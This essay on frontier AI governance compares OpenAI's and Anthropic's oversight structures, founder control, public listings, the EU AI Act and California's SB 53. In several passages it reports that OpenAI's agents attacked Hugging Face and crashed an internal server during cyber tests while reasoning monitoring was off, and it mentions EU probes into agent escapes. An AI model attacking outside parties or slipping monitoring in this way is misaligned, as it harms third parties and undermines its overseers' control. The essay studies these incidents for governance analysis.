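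Staffing may matter more. The SSC consists of part-time directors, and the campaign found no public sign that anyone worked for the Foundation full-time on overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and still had no chief executive. During the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part that "ensures safety". Taylor was answering a question about safety research, so the remark doesn't prove he thinks the Foundation has no duty of oversight. The description is still odd, because the Foundation can stop the company's products.

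The campaign's case on the mission-only rule depends on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, four days before the attack began. Its system for monitoring the models' reasoning was not running on those tests. This is strong evidence of poor judgement, but it does not show that anybody put shareholders first, because engineers can underestimate a danger without thinking about money.

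It is also unclear whether the SSC knew about the warning signs and so could have acted on them. Сизов (2026) wrote in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, that the committee had the final say on releases such as Astra's, that Kolter had not publicly discussed the recent incidents, and that OpenAI had not responded to a question about his views. OpenAI did say that the SSC would oversee its investigation of the attack.

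Christiano's appointment resolved one of the campaign's complaints in the same month. When the Foundation announced it, it credited the attorneys general with strengthening its governance but did not mention staff for the SSC. The company must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. The first is due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain wanted that report to explain what the SSC had been told before the attack, and when and why the SSC had delayed models. The memorandum requires only that the report demonstrate progress, so OpenAI could comply without explaining any of this.

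### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) influences the company mainly by electing directors. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investors' guide, describes it as an independent five-member body with a special class of voting shares and a right to elect more directors over time. It now elects a majority of the board. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous, they could not halt it themselves, but they could elect directors who would.

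The first five trustees, named in 2023, came from global health and development charities, a policy research institute and AI safety research. One of them, Christiano, left in 2024 to work for the US government. The membership has since changed, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still thinks the trust looks well suited to governing a company but not to AI safety. A trustee with a background in public health can judge whether an executive is honest, but needs different knowledge, or advisers who have it, to judge whether a safeguard will hold.

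Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public, shows that the company's founders also have great power. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which carried Reuters' account of an earlier draft, reports that the seven founders control a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on important matters, including the election of some directors. A majority of the seven decides how to vote that share, so four people can outvote all other shareholders combined on these matters. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, which covers the final prospectus, gives the same percentage and reports that the trust can elect most of the board.

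When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The founders' share makes it much clearer who might do this. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will run the company only after enough founders have left.

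If he is right, the trust protects Anthropic from outside investors far better than from its own leaders. Suppose the directors it elected dismissed Amodei, one of the seven founders, over a safety dispute. If most of the other founders and the staff backed him, they could vote to overrule the trust. A popular leader and his employees defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 by threatening to leave, but a similar group at Anthropic could defeat the board under the company's own rules.

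Control by the seven founders gives no one outside the group a way to stop them if they are wrong. The founders can reply that they set up the company because they cared about safety, and that spreading control among seven people is safer than giving it to one. Investors who want faster releases also cannot remove them. These are reasons to trust these particular founders.

### Companies without a special safety body

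Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no equivalent of the SSC or the LTBT. Their boards can halt a model, as any board can, but nobody outside ordinary management has that specific job. SpaceX is included because Elon Musk merged his AI company xAI into it (Arroyo, 2026, *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*).

Founders also have unusual power at all three. At Alphabet and Meta, they own shares with ten votes each and can outvote the other shareholders. The Straits Times reports that SpaceX's recent listing concentrated power in Musk. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he could ignore a serious danger without risking defeat in a shareholder vote, unlike the chief executive of an ordinary company.

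Meta is already an example of how little other shareholders can do. Activists tried for years to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, but the company resisted and they could not make it act. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, so the activists had correctly identified a large risk to the company.

Founder control can also help safety. If Zuckerberg held back a model for a year, no investor could dismiss him for it, whereas the chief executive of a company with scattered shareholders might lose the job. The structure allows a founder to be more cautious or more reckless than the market wants, without favouring either.

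### What a stock market listing changes

A company that lists its shares has to publish much more information. Anthropic's prospectus contained its revenue and losses, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* noted that five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The prospectus also revealed the delay to the company's next model a month before Amodei announced it. Investors needed to know these things because they affect the share price. A dangerous test result might never appear in a prospectus if nobody expects it to affect profits.

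The prospectus also warns of "catastrophic existential risks to humanity", according to Kahawatungu. Such a warning mainly protects the company, because investors who lose money can sue over false or misleading statements, and a company that has disclosed a danger is harder to accuse of hiding it. People who own no shares gain some information from the warning but no right to do anything about it.

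Listing on a stock exchange makes it easier for shareholders of a Delaware PBC to sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose. Shareholders normally need to own 2 per cent of the company between them to bring such a case, which would be $26 billion of shares at Anthropic's recent value of about $1.3 trillion. For a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough, so many pension funds and some wealthy individuals could sue. They would still struggle to win, because courts defer to directors who are well informed and have no personal interest in the decision. Most shareholders would also rather sue over a falling share price than over too little caution.

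The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO* explains that Anthropic could not sell any shares until its registration with the US Securities and Exchange Commission took effect. No federal regulator has to approve a frontier model before its release. American law therefore gives buyers of Anthropic's shares a protection that it does not give people the company's models might harm.

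A listing also brings pressure to keep growing. Anthropic's named contracts for computing power total roughly $637 billion, about 14 times its annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The payments are spread over years and revenue has been rising very fast, so the company may well be able to afford them. But a long pause would stop much of that growth while the payments continued. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the company's structure could lead to decisions that hurt their returns, which gives directors some protection if they choose caution.

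Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow its development of frontier models unless the whole industry does. He also points to the company's claim that it will fall behind competitors if it cannot use AI to improve AI. His reading of the general policy is fair, but Anthropic did delay one model on its own, and a six-week delay is much easier to explain to shareholders than a two-year one.

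OpenAI has not yet gone public. If it does, the memorandum will still require 21 days' notice before any change that weakens the Foundation's special shares. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that those shares and the SSC's contractual rights will stay the same after it goes public.

### *Musk v. Altman* and the power to enforce a mission

In his lawsuit, Musk argued that OpenAI's leaders had broken the terms on which he gave the nonprofit about $44 million. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose.

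Even so, the trial did more to inform the public about OpenAI's oversight than any official body had, and without it Kolter's account of the SSC's two requests might never have become public. But the person who brought the case was one of the richest in the world, and a smaller donor could hardly have afforded to.

A charity's intended beneficiaries usually cannot sue to enforce its purpose. The law leaves this mostly to attorneys general, partly because charities could not function if anyone who disliked a decision could take them to court. That reasoning is especially strong for OpenAI, whose intended beneficiaries are everyone on earth. But if an attorney general decides not to act, almost nobody else can. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit in April 2025, and he and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, later negotiated with OpenAI instead of trying to block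 the restructuring in court.

If the two attorneys general had not negotiated with OpenAI, its nonprofit would probably have lost control of the company. Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, so no attorney general supervises its mission in the same way, and its shareholders would have to enforce its public purpose themselves. Alphabet and Meta have no such public purpose for shareholders to enforce.

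### The failures of 2023 under the new structures

The table applies four weaknesses from the 2023 dispute to the structures of late 2026.

| Weakness in 2023 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board relied on the chief executive for information | SSC chair sees what the company's board sees; no known staff of its own | Trust elects most directors, but they still rely largely on management | Directors rely largely on management |
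| Staff and investors could defeat the board | Staff can still leave; investors can remove a third of directors a year | Founders and staff can overrule the trust, on Mowshowitz's reading | Founders can outvote investors; staff can still leave |
| The board gave no reasons anyone could check | Yearly public report, but no duty to explain a halt or a release | Must disclose what matters to investors | Must disclose what matters to investors |
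| No public body could step in | Two attorneys general can go to court | Shareholders can sue over the public purpose | Shareholders can sue, mainly over their own losses |

OpenAI has improved most on outside enforcement. If its directors lost confidence in the chief executive today, they could take their evidence to an official with the power to investigate and go to court.

The problem of information has changed little since 2023. Kolter has a right to everything the company's board regularly receives, and to any extra safety material it is given. He therefore gets the same papers as the other directors, but in 2023 the directors complained that what they were told was unreliable. The memorandum also lets the Foundation use the company's employees and research, free of charge, when it reasonably needs them. That right would be far more useful if the SSC had a few full-time investigators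 who reported to it and could question engineers without going through the chief executive. If the company and the Foundation disagree about what the Foundation needs, the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide, but nine of that board's eleven members also sit on the company's board.

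## Should companies or public bodies decide?

On 4 October 2026 Sam Altman told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it, according to Reuters' *AI benefits warrant accepting some risks, says OpenAI's Sam Altman*. He ruled out "the really catastrophic risks", such as a serious loss of control to AI, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Says AI's Benefits Are Worth 'Bad Things Happening'* (2026). Illinois governor JB Pritzker replied that Altman should not decide which bad things humanity has to accept. Senator Bernie Sanders asked whether they included mass extinction, as Cybernews' *Sam Altman's AI harms remark draws fierce backlash* reports.

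That answers Sanders's objection but not Pritzker's, which was about who decides. Someone has to decide which harms are worth accepting and which would be catastrophic, and at present the companies do so on behalf of people who did not choose them.

### Consent and authority

One argument for letting public bodies decide is that it is wrong to expose people to serious danger without their consent, and a frontier company does this whenever it releases a risky model. People who use ChatGPT have at least accepted its terms of service, but if a criminal uses a model to steal a hospital's records, the patients never agreed to that risk.

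Defenders of the companies have a good reply to anyone who demands individual consent. They can say that nobody could obtain it from eight billion people, and that ordinary life does not require it, since drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them. But drivers do not choose their own speed limits. A legislature sets the limits, and pedestrians can vote for its members, so the example supports public rules for risks that people cannot refuse one by one.

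It is harder to say which public should make the rules. An engineered epidemic would not stop at the American border, but an American regulator would have no mandate from the roughly 96 per cent of the world's population that is not American. It would still have a mandate from the American public, which a company's directors do not have.

A second argument, made by the legal scholar Abiri, is that anyone who exercises power over the public needs the public's authorisation, however careful they are. One objection is that companies affect the public all the time without it. A carmaker that builds heavier cars makes the roads more dangerous for cyclists, yet we usually think it only has to obey the law. This objection is strongest where a legislature has considered the danger and chosen to leave it to companies. The US Congress has not yet settled whether a frontier model should need anyone's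 approval, and its silence is weak evidence that it is content with the present arrangement.

Altman also argues against concentrated private power. Contrasting OpenAI with Anthropic in the October interview, he called the view that "a single lab in San Francisco" should keep the technology and work out how to share its benefits "a completely unacceptable trade-off". He prefers competition, wide access and light regulation. Competition stops one company from deciding everything, but if five companies can each release a dangerous model, the least cautious determines how much danger everyone faces, and the public has no more say than before.

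### What a company leaves out of its calculation

Companies also have a financial interest in going ahead, and they cannot lose more than they are worth. Suppose a company can release a model now or test it for another three months. Releasing it now would earn the company an extra $2 billion but add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that does $5 trillion of harm. The company is worth $1 trillion, so that is the most it can lose.

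| | Company | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from early release | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Expected loss | 0.1% × $1 trillion = $1 billion | 0.1% × $5 trillion = $5 billion |
| Balance | +$1 billion | −$3 billion |
| Balance if users also gain $4 billion | +$1 billion | +$1 billion |

The company weighs $2 billion against $1 billion and releases the model. Society's expected loss is $5 billion, so even after counting the company's $2 billion profit as a gain to society, the release leaves society $3 billion worse off on average. This can happen even when everyone at the company is honest, judges the risk correctly, and does what shareholders normally expect.

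Courts can correct only part of the problem. If the disaster happened, a judge could order the company to pay the full $5 trillion, but it would go bankrupt after paying $1 trillion and leave the rest to the victims and taxpayers. Amodei accepts that liability is not enough to ensure safety, but argues that companies should stay liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation. Mowshowitz quotes this passage and agrees with it.

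The companies' best answer is that their executives care about more than the share price. They and their families would also suffer in an epidemic, and both OpenAI and Anthropic gave up some commercial advantage for safety in 2026. This is a reason to expect better behaviour than the table predicts, but it is a poor basis for a permanent arrangement because executives change and outsiders cannot easily check their motives.

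In the last row of the table, early release also brings users $4 billion in benefits that they do not pay for, such as a medicine that reaches patients three months sooner. Society now gains $6 billion and expects to lose $5 billion, so release is the right decision. A regulator might well refuse it anyway. If newspapers and politicians blame the regulator for every disaster and never for a delay, its officials have reason to count the $5 billion of expected harm and ignore the $6 billion of gains. Patients will not complain about the delay, because they will not know that they are missing a medicine that nobody has discovered yet.

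The size of the risk matters as much as who judges it. Counting the benefits to users, release is good for society if it adds less than 0.12 percentage points to the chance of disaster. The company would release the model at any added risk below 0.2 points, and the blame-averse regulator would refuse at any added risk above zero. Nobody can currently estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten. The example therefore shows which way each decision-maker is likely to err, but not which of them would be right about a real model.

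The source of the company's money also matters. If its extra $2 billion comes from customers who would otherwise have bought a similar model from a competitor, society gains only the users' $4 billion, and release is wrong again. Companies racing each other may earn much of their money this way.

### Knowledge, speed and the cost of delay

The first argument for letting companies decide is that they know their models best. Their engineers have trained the model, watched it fail and built the safeguards. An official who reads a summary of their tests may block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. This is a strong reason to let companies do much of the testing, but it does not make them the right people to set the limit on risk, because engineers can know how a model behaves without knowing how much danger other people should bear.

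Companies also lack some knowledge that a public body could have. Altman and Greg Brockman complain in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that they make consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. A regulator with access to every frontier company could find out whether they do.

Speed is a better argument for letting companies decide. A developer can stop a training run within minutes, while a legislature may take years to pass a law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Yet he wants governments to have more power over AI. These positions are compatible because a legislature can create an agency that can then act quickly. Financial regulators, for instance,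 can close a failing bank over a weekend without a new law.

A fast regulator can still make bad decisions. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, warned that officials testing a model before its release would be under so much pressure to finish quickly that they could easily rush, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). She would rather have officials assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. This would ease some of the pressure because no launch would be waiting for the result. It would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which staff could misuse or an adversary could steal.

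Delaying AI development can harm people. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research as much as he expects, a year's delay could lead to many deaths. He still wants to slow down, because some disasters would be permanent and most delays are not. His argument is reasonable for a delay of weeks that makes a catastrophe much less likely but less convincing for a delay of years that achieves little, so a regulator needs some way to tell the two apart.

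*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports Mark Zuckerberg's concern that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead over China. Amodei estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A single one-month delay would use up a fraction of that lead, but if a regulator delayed every model by a month and Chinese developers did not slow down too, the lead could disappear in a few years.

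### When the government is the danger

A public body with the authority to stop AI models could also abuse it. Officials might block a model because its answers embarrass the president, or delay one company to help another. In June 2026 the US government clashed with Anthropic over its Fable and Mythos models. Axios concluded that the government now had the power and the willingness to stop a frontier model. According to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026), Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two critics of heavy regulation, objected to this "escalation of government intervention" and said that people should worry even if they disliked Anthropic's views on regulation.

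Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a similar complaint about Amodei's November essay from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He said that Amodei wrote a great deal about making AI safe but nothing about constraining its regulators. He is right that good intentions are no safeguard in a regulator, just as they are none in a company. But the June clash suggests that denying the government a legal power to stop models does not prevent it from intervening. A law could limit the grounds on which officials may act, make them give reasons and let a company appeal to a court. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) notes that Amodei wants the authorities to follow a clear procedure when they block a model.

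A government might also accept more risk than a company does. The best example so far is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, in which the company held to limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance that the department wanted to remove.

The department had a stronger case than Anthropic's admirers tend to admit. An elected president chooses its leaders, Congress funds it, and it was asking only for lawful uses. Anyone who thinks companies lack the authority to make decisions for the public should be uneasy when a company overrules the military about weapons. Another company might refuse to let the military use its technology to defend an ally.

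Anthropic could answer that it was not overruling anybody, because the department remained free to build autonomous weapons with another supplier's model. "Lawful" is also a low bar for a technology this new, since it includes everything that legislators have not yet banned. Besides taking its business elsewhere, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which makes refusing far riskier for the next company that considers it.

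If a public body has the power to forbid releases, a dangerous model can be released only if both the company and the public body allow it. But when the government can compel a company to drop a safeguard, the government alone decides whether the safeguard is needed. The Anthropic dispute is a strong objection to the power to compel, but hardly to the power to forbid. A law could therefore set a minimum standard and leave companies free to be stricter.

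Giving both the company and the government a veto would hold back more good models as well as more bad ones. It would also achieve nothing when a reckless company and a permissive government both want to proceed. This is a realistic worry in the United States, where President Trump has largely dismissed calls for new restrictions because he thinks they would help Chinese competitors. In a democracy, the legislature is the natural body to set limits on military AI, but it was not a party to the dispute.

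### Dividing the decision

Most of these arguments apply to only one part of the decision. Companies know the most about their models, but they have a weak claim to decide how much risk the public should accept. Legislatures have a better claim, but few legislators could judge a test of a model's hacking abilities. This is the case for a middle position, in which public bodies set the acceptable level of risk, companies show that their models meet it, and outsiders check the evidence. Ministers and Britain's safety regulator divided the work roughly this way at Canvey Island.

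For this to work, the public body needs a mandate from a legislature and a limit clear enough to apply. An instruction to prevent "unreasonable risk" would leave the value judgement to whoever interprets it, probably the company's lawyers. The limit should also account for benefits, or the regulator will behave like the one in the invented example. A legislature could require the regulator to publish its reasons for refusing a model, including what it thinks people will lose from the delay.

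The company should also have to show that its model is safe enough. The evidence is now so poor that the outcome may depend on who has the burden of proof. If a regulator must show that a model is dangerous before stopping it, nearly every model will go ahead, whereas putting the burden on the company will delay some harmless models.

Outside evaluators need enough access to catch a misleading account, and they need to be independent of the company they check. PYMNTS asks who would select the evaluators, who would pay them and who would gain when development slows. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Anthropic has proposed assigning assessors to companies at random. Random assignment would stop a company from choosing a lenient assessor.

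A check also has to affect what the company does. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone can write rules for them that a company could not game. He points to Anthropic's response to SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Anthropic wrote one document for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate. An auditor who checks the document written for the law may learn little about how the company makes decisions under its policy.

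The final requirement is that someone other than the company can stop a deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the federal plans that OpenAI and Anthropic published eight days apart. Under OpenAI's plan the evaluator cannot block deployment, whereas Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse it. The institute also finds that most of what OpenAI's plan would need to work does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

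### What the companies propose

Amodei's essay of 30 November comes closest to the middle position. He wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants compliance to be mandatory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. Under his proposal, government agencies, or outsiders they license, would test frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could then block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

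In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a policy page that accompanied Amodei's June essay, Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to stop or discourage the release of any model with a significant risk of causing a catastrophe. It also warned against overly broad regulatory power. Five months later, Amodei wanted the government's power to cover training and internal use as well. The change makes sense, because a power over release alone would not have stopped the internal test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

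He would have an agency set capability thresholds instead of capping the computing power that companies use. The agency could block the training or deployment of models that reached those thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as WPXI quotes him. He gives no figures for the thresholds, so it is unclear how often the agency would use this power.

Altman and Brockman published their own essay a few hours later. They want limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. They write that "society must answer" the question of how far AI should go beyond people. Altman called it "a very deep question" in a post the same day, according to NDTV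 Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

The essay is vague about how society would give its answer. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the essay relies on standards shared by the developers and gives governments no specific role. It does not say where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI's leaders were more specific in 2023, when, according to Business Standard, they proposed international oversight of advanced AI, with independent inspections and possible restrictions on deployment.

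OpenAI would measure progress mainly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A common measure would be useful, and Amodei welcomed the idea. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, and a public body that adopted this measure would depend on the company for the figures it was supposed to judge.

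OpenAI's lobbyists have gone further than the essay. PYMNTS reports that they backed a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would place outside evaluators inside the leading companies, and that OpenAI has supported tougher state laws. The table compares the main proposals from five companies, based largely on summaries by Pielemeier and colleagues.

| Company | Role of a public body | Could it stop a model? |
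|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sets capability thresholds; tests models or licenses others to do so | Yes: release, training and internal use |
| OpenAI | Tests models through the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The proposal does not say |
| Google | Supervises a body, funded by the industry, to which developers certify their own models | It would have no general power to block |
| Microsoft (2023) | Licenses the most capable models and the data centres that train them | Yes, by refusing a licence |
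| Meta | Receives partly trained models and technical staff from companies during training | No review before release |

Google's plan would leave most of the decision with the companies. Its auditors would at first mainly check whether a company had followed its own stated process, so a company with a weak process could pass. Microsoft's plan gives a public body much more power, but it dates from 2023. Meta's offer of early access would let officials see a model before it was finished, which could teach them a great deal, but they would have no power to act on what they learned.

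People outside the leading companies are also divided. Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, focuses on making AI companies decide in the public interest. Pielemeier and colleagues cite Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI for businesses, as one of the competitors pushing back against the leading companies' calls for regulation.

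### Whether the largest companies want to shut out rivals

In its post about those calls, Cohere asks who gets to define the rules for AI. Critics have long accused the largest companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to suit itself. Amodei acknowledged in September that his support for regulation had led to this accusation. Le Pogam argues that only frontier companies can afford large legal teams, so they will write the rules and shut others out.

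Anthropic proposes exempting smaller companies. Its June framework would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A start-up that builds products on other companies' models would not be covered.

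Exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue protects small companies better than medium-sized ones. Suppose compliance costs every covered developer $50 million a year. A company that has just reached the threshold would spend 10 per cent of its revenue on compliance, while Anthropic would spend about 0.1 per cent. A legislature could reduce the gap by charging fees in proportion to revenue and paying for some evaluations itself. Exemptions are also risky because a small company may one day train a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic suggests reviewing the exemption criteria every year and eventually basing them on what a model can do.

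Other parts of Amodei's plan are hard to explain as an attempt at capture. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable even if they obey the federal law. A company that wanted to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite. He also proposes a wait before a new model can help build its successor, which would hurt the leading company most because competitors could use the time to catch up.

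Anthropic still has a self-interested reason to support regulation. It has delayed a model voluntarily, while Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A law that slowed both companies would remove a disadvantage that Anthropic now bears alone. But careful companies would want such a law for the same reason, so the motive does not show whether the law is good. Asking who would control each provision is more useful. OpenAI's perplexity figures and Google's industry-funded body both deserve suspicion on this test, because each would leave the companies in charge of something meant to restrain them.

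Capture can also happen slowly, after a good law has passed. Most people who understand frontier models work, or used to work, for the companies that make them, which pay far more than a government does. An agency that cannot hire enough of these people will have to ask the companies to explain their own test results.

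## What governments can require, stop and punish

On 11 September 2026, a journalist asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, about the attacks by OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). No American official has an equivalent power specifically for frontier models. American law relies mainly on companies to publish their safety plans and follow them.

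### The European Union's AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to do large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A company can argue that its model should be exempt, and the European Commission can add a model that took fewer calculations to train. The law covers any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

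These companies must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The Commission's list of dangers includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, run its own tests and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine the company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Losing the European market would cost most companies far more than 3 per cent of turnover, which is about eleven days' sales.

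The Commission would normally ask for information first, test the model if the answers were inadequate, and restrict it only if milder measures seemed unlikely to work. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release. But the Act does not make a company wait for permission to release it. A recall would achieve little once a model's weights were public.

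The European Commission's powers are weakest over training and internal use. The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though the scope of that exemption is open to dispute. The Commission could keep a model off the European market while its developer in San Francisco continued to train it and use it internally.

### Who sets the limit under the Code of Practice

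The AI Act does not specify how much systemic risk is acceptable. A company can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign at all. Meta has the same legal duties as the others, but it must persuade the Commission that its own way of meeting them is good enough.

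The safety chapter has each company write its own criteria for acceptable risk. The company must divide each systemic risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, explain why it chose them, and leave a safety margin. It may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable under those criteria. The AI Office receives the company's framework and a report on each model, which is normally due by the time the model goes on the market.

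Suppose one company limits the risk it adds of a deliberate epidemic to 1 in 10,000 a year, and another sets its limit at 1 in 1,000. Both could sign the code, justify their limits and keep to them. The AI Office could tell the second company that its reasons were poor, but neither the Act nor the code sets a numerical limit that officials could hold it to.

The code therefore leaves the value judgement to the company but lets officials question its reasons and, if they find the risk serious enough, overrule it. This is accountability in Bovens's sense, but it gives the public much less than the residents of Canvey Island had, where ministers decided what level of risk was tolerable. The Commission could get closer to that by rejecting weak criteria and publishing its reasons, so that other companies learned where the limit was.

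Starting this way made sense because nobody in 2025 could have written a reliable numerical limit for loss of control, and a bad one would have been hard to change. But the arrangement depends on officials who can tell a sound justification from one that only sounds plausible. The Commission added 38 people to the AI Office in the summer of 2026, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), and they have to monitor American and Chinese developers as well as European ones.

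In November, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that they want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about computing use and test results.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to *KI-Angriffe*, a report based on an interview with the German news agency dpa. The code contains no such rule. OpenAI gave Astra its highest danger rating and released it with safeguards, which the code allows if a signatory's own criteria treat the remaining risk as acceptable.

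### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Some went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company that gives incomplete or misleading answers can be fined for that alone. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. He takes the requests as a sign that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

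Virkkunen later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the tests in which their models had attacked other organisations. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed and whether newer models were becoming harder to monitor.

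Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, though the decision could be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. By early December, the Commission had not announced a fine or restricted a frontier model under the Act.

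A case against OpenAI would test how far the law applies to internal testing. OpenAI could cite the exemption for research, but Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. OpenAI might also argue that its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before the power to fine began in August. However, the underlying duties were already a year old by August.

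The Commission would also have to accept a political fight with President Trump. Soares reports that when it fined Google €890 million under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Recalling ChatGPT's underlying model would anger him far more. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. The sixth month ends in early February 2027.

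### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, a risk that older laws did not cover.

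SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. An AI model could cause one by helping someone make a biological weapon, for example. The law sets no limit on the probability of such an incident. Each company chooses its own capability thresholds and describes how it will respond when a model reaches them.

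California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 13 minutes, so bad publicity would probably hurt it more than the fine. A company also breaks the law if it violates its own published framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. This may help explain why Anthropic keeps the framework the law requires separate from its more detailed policy.

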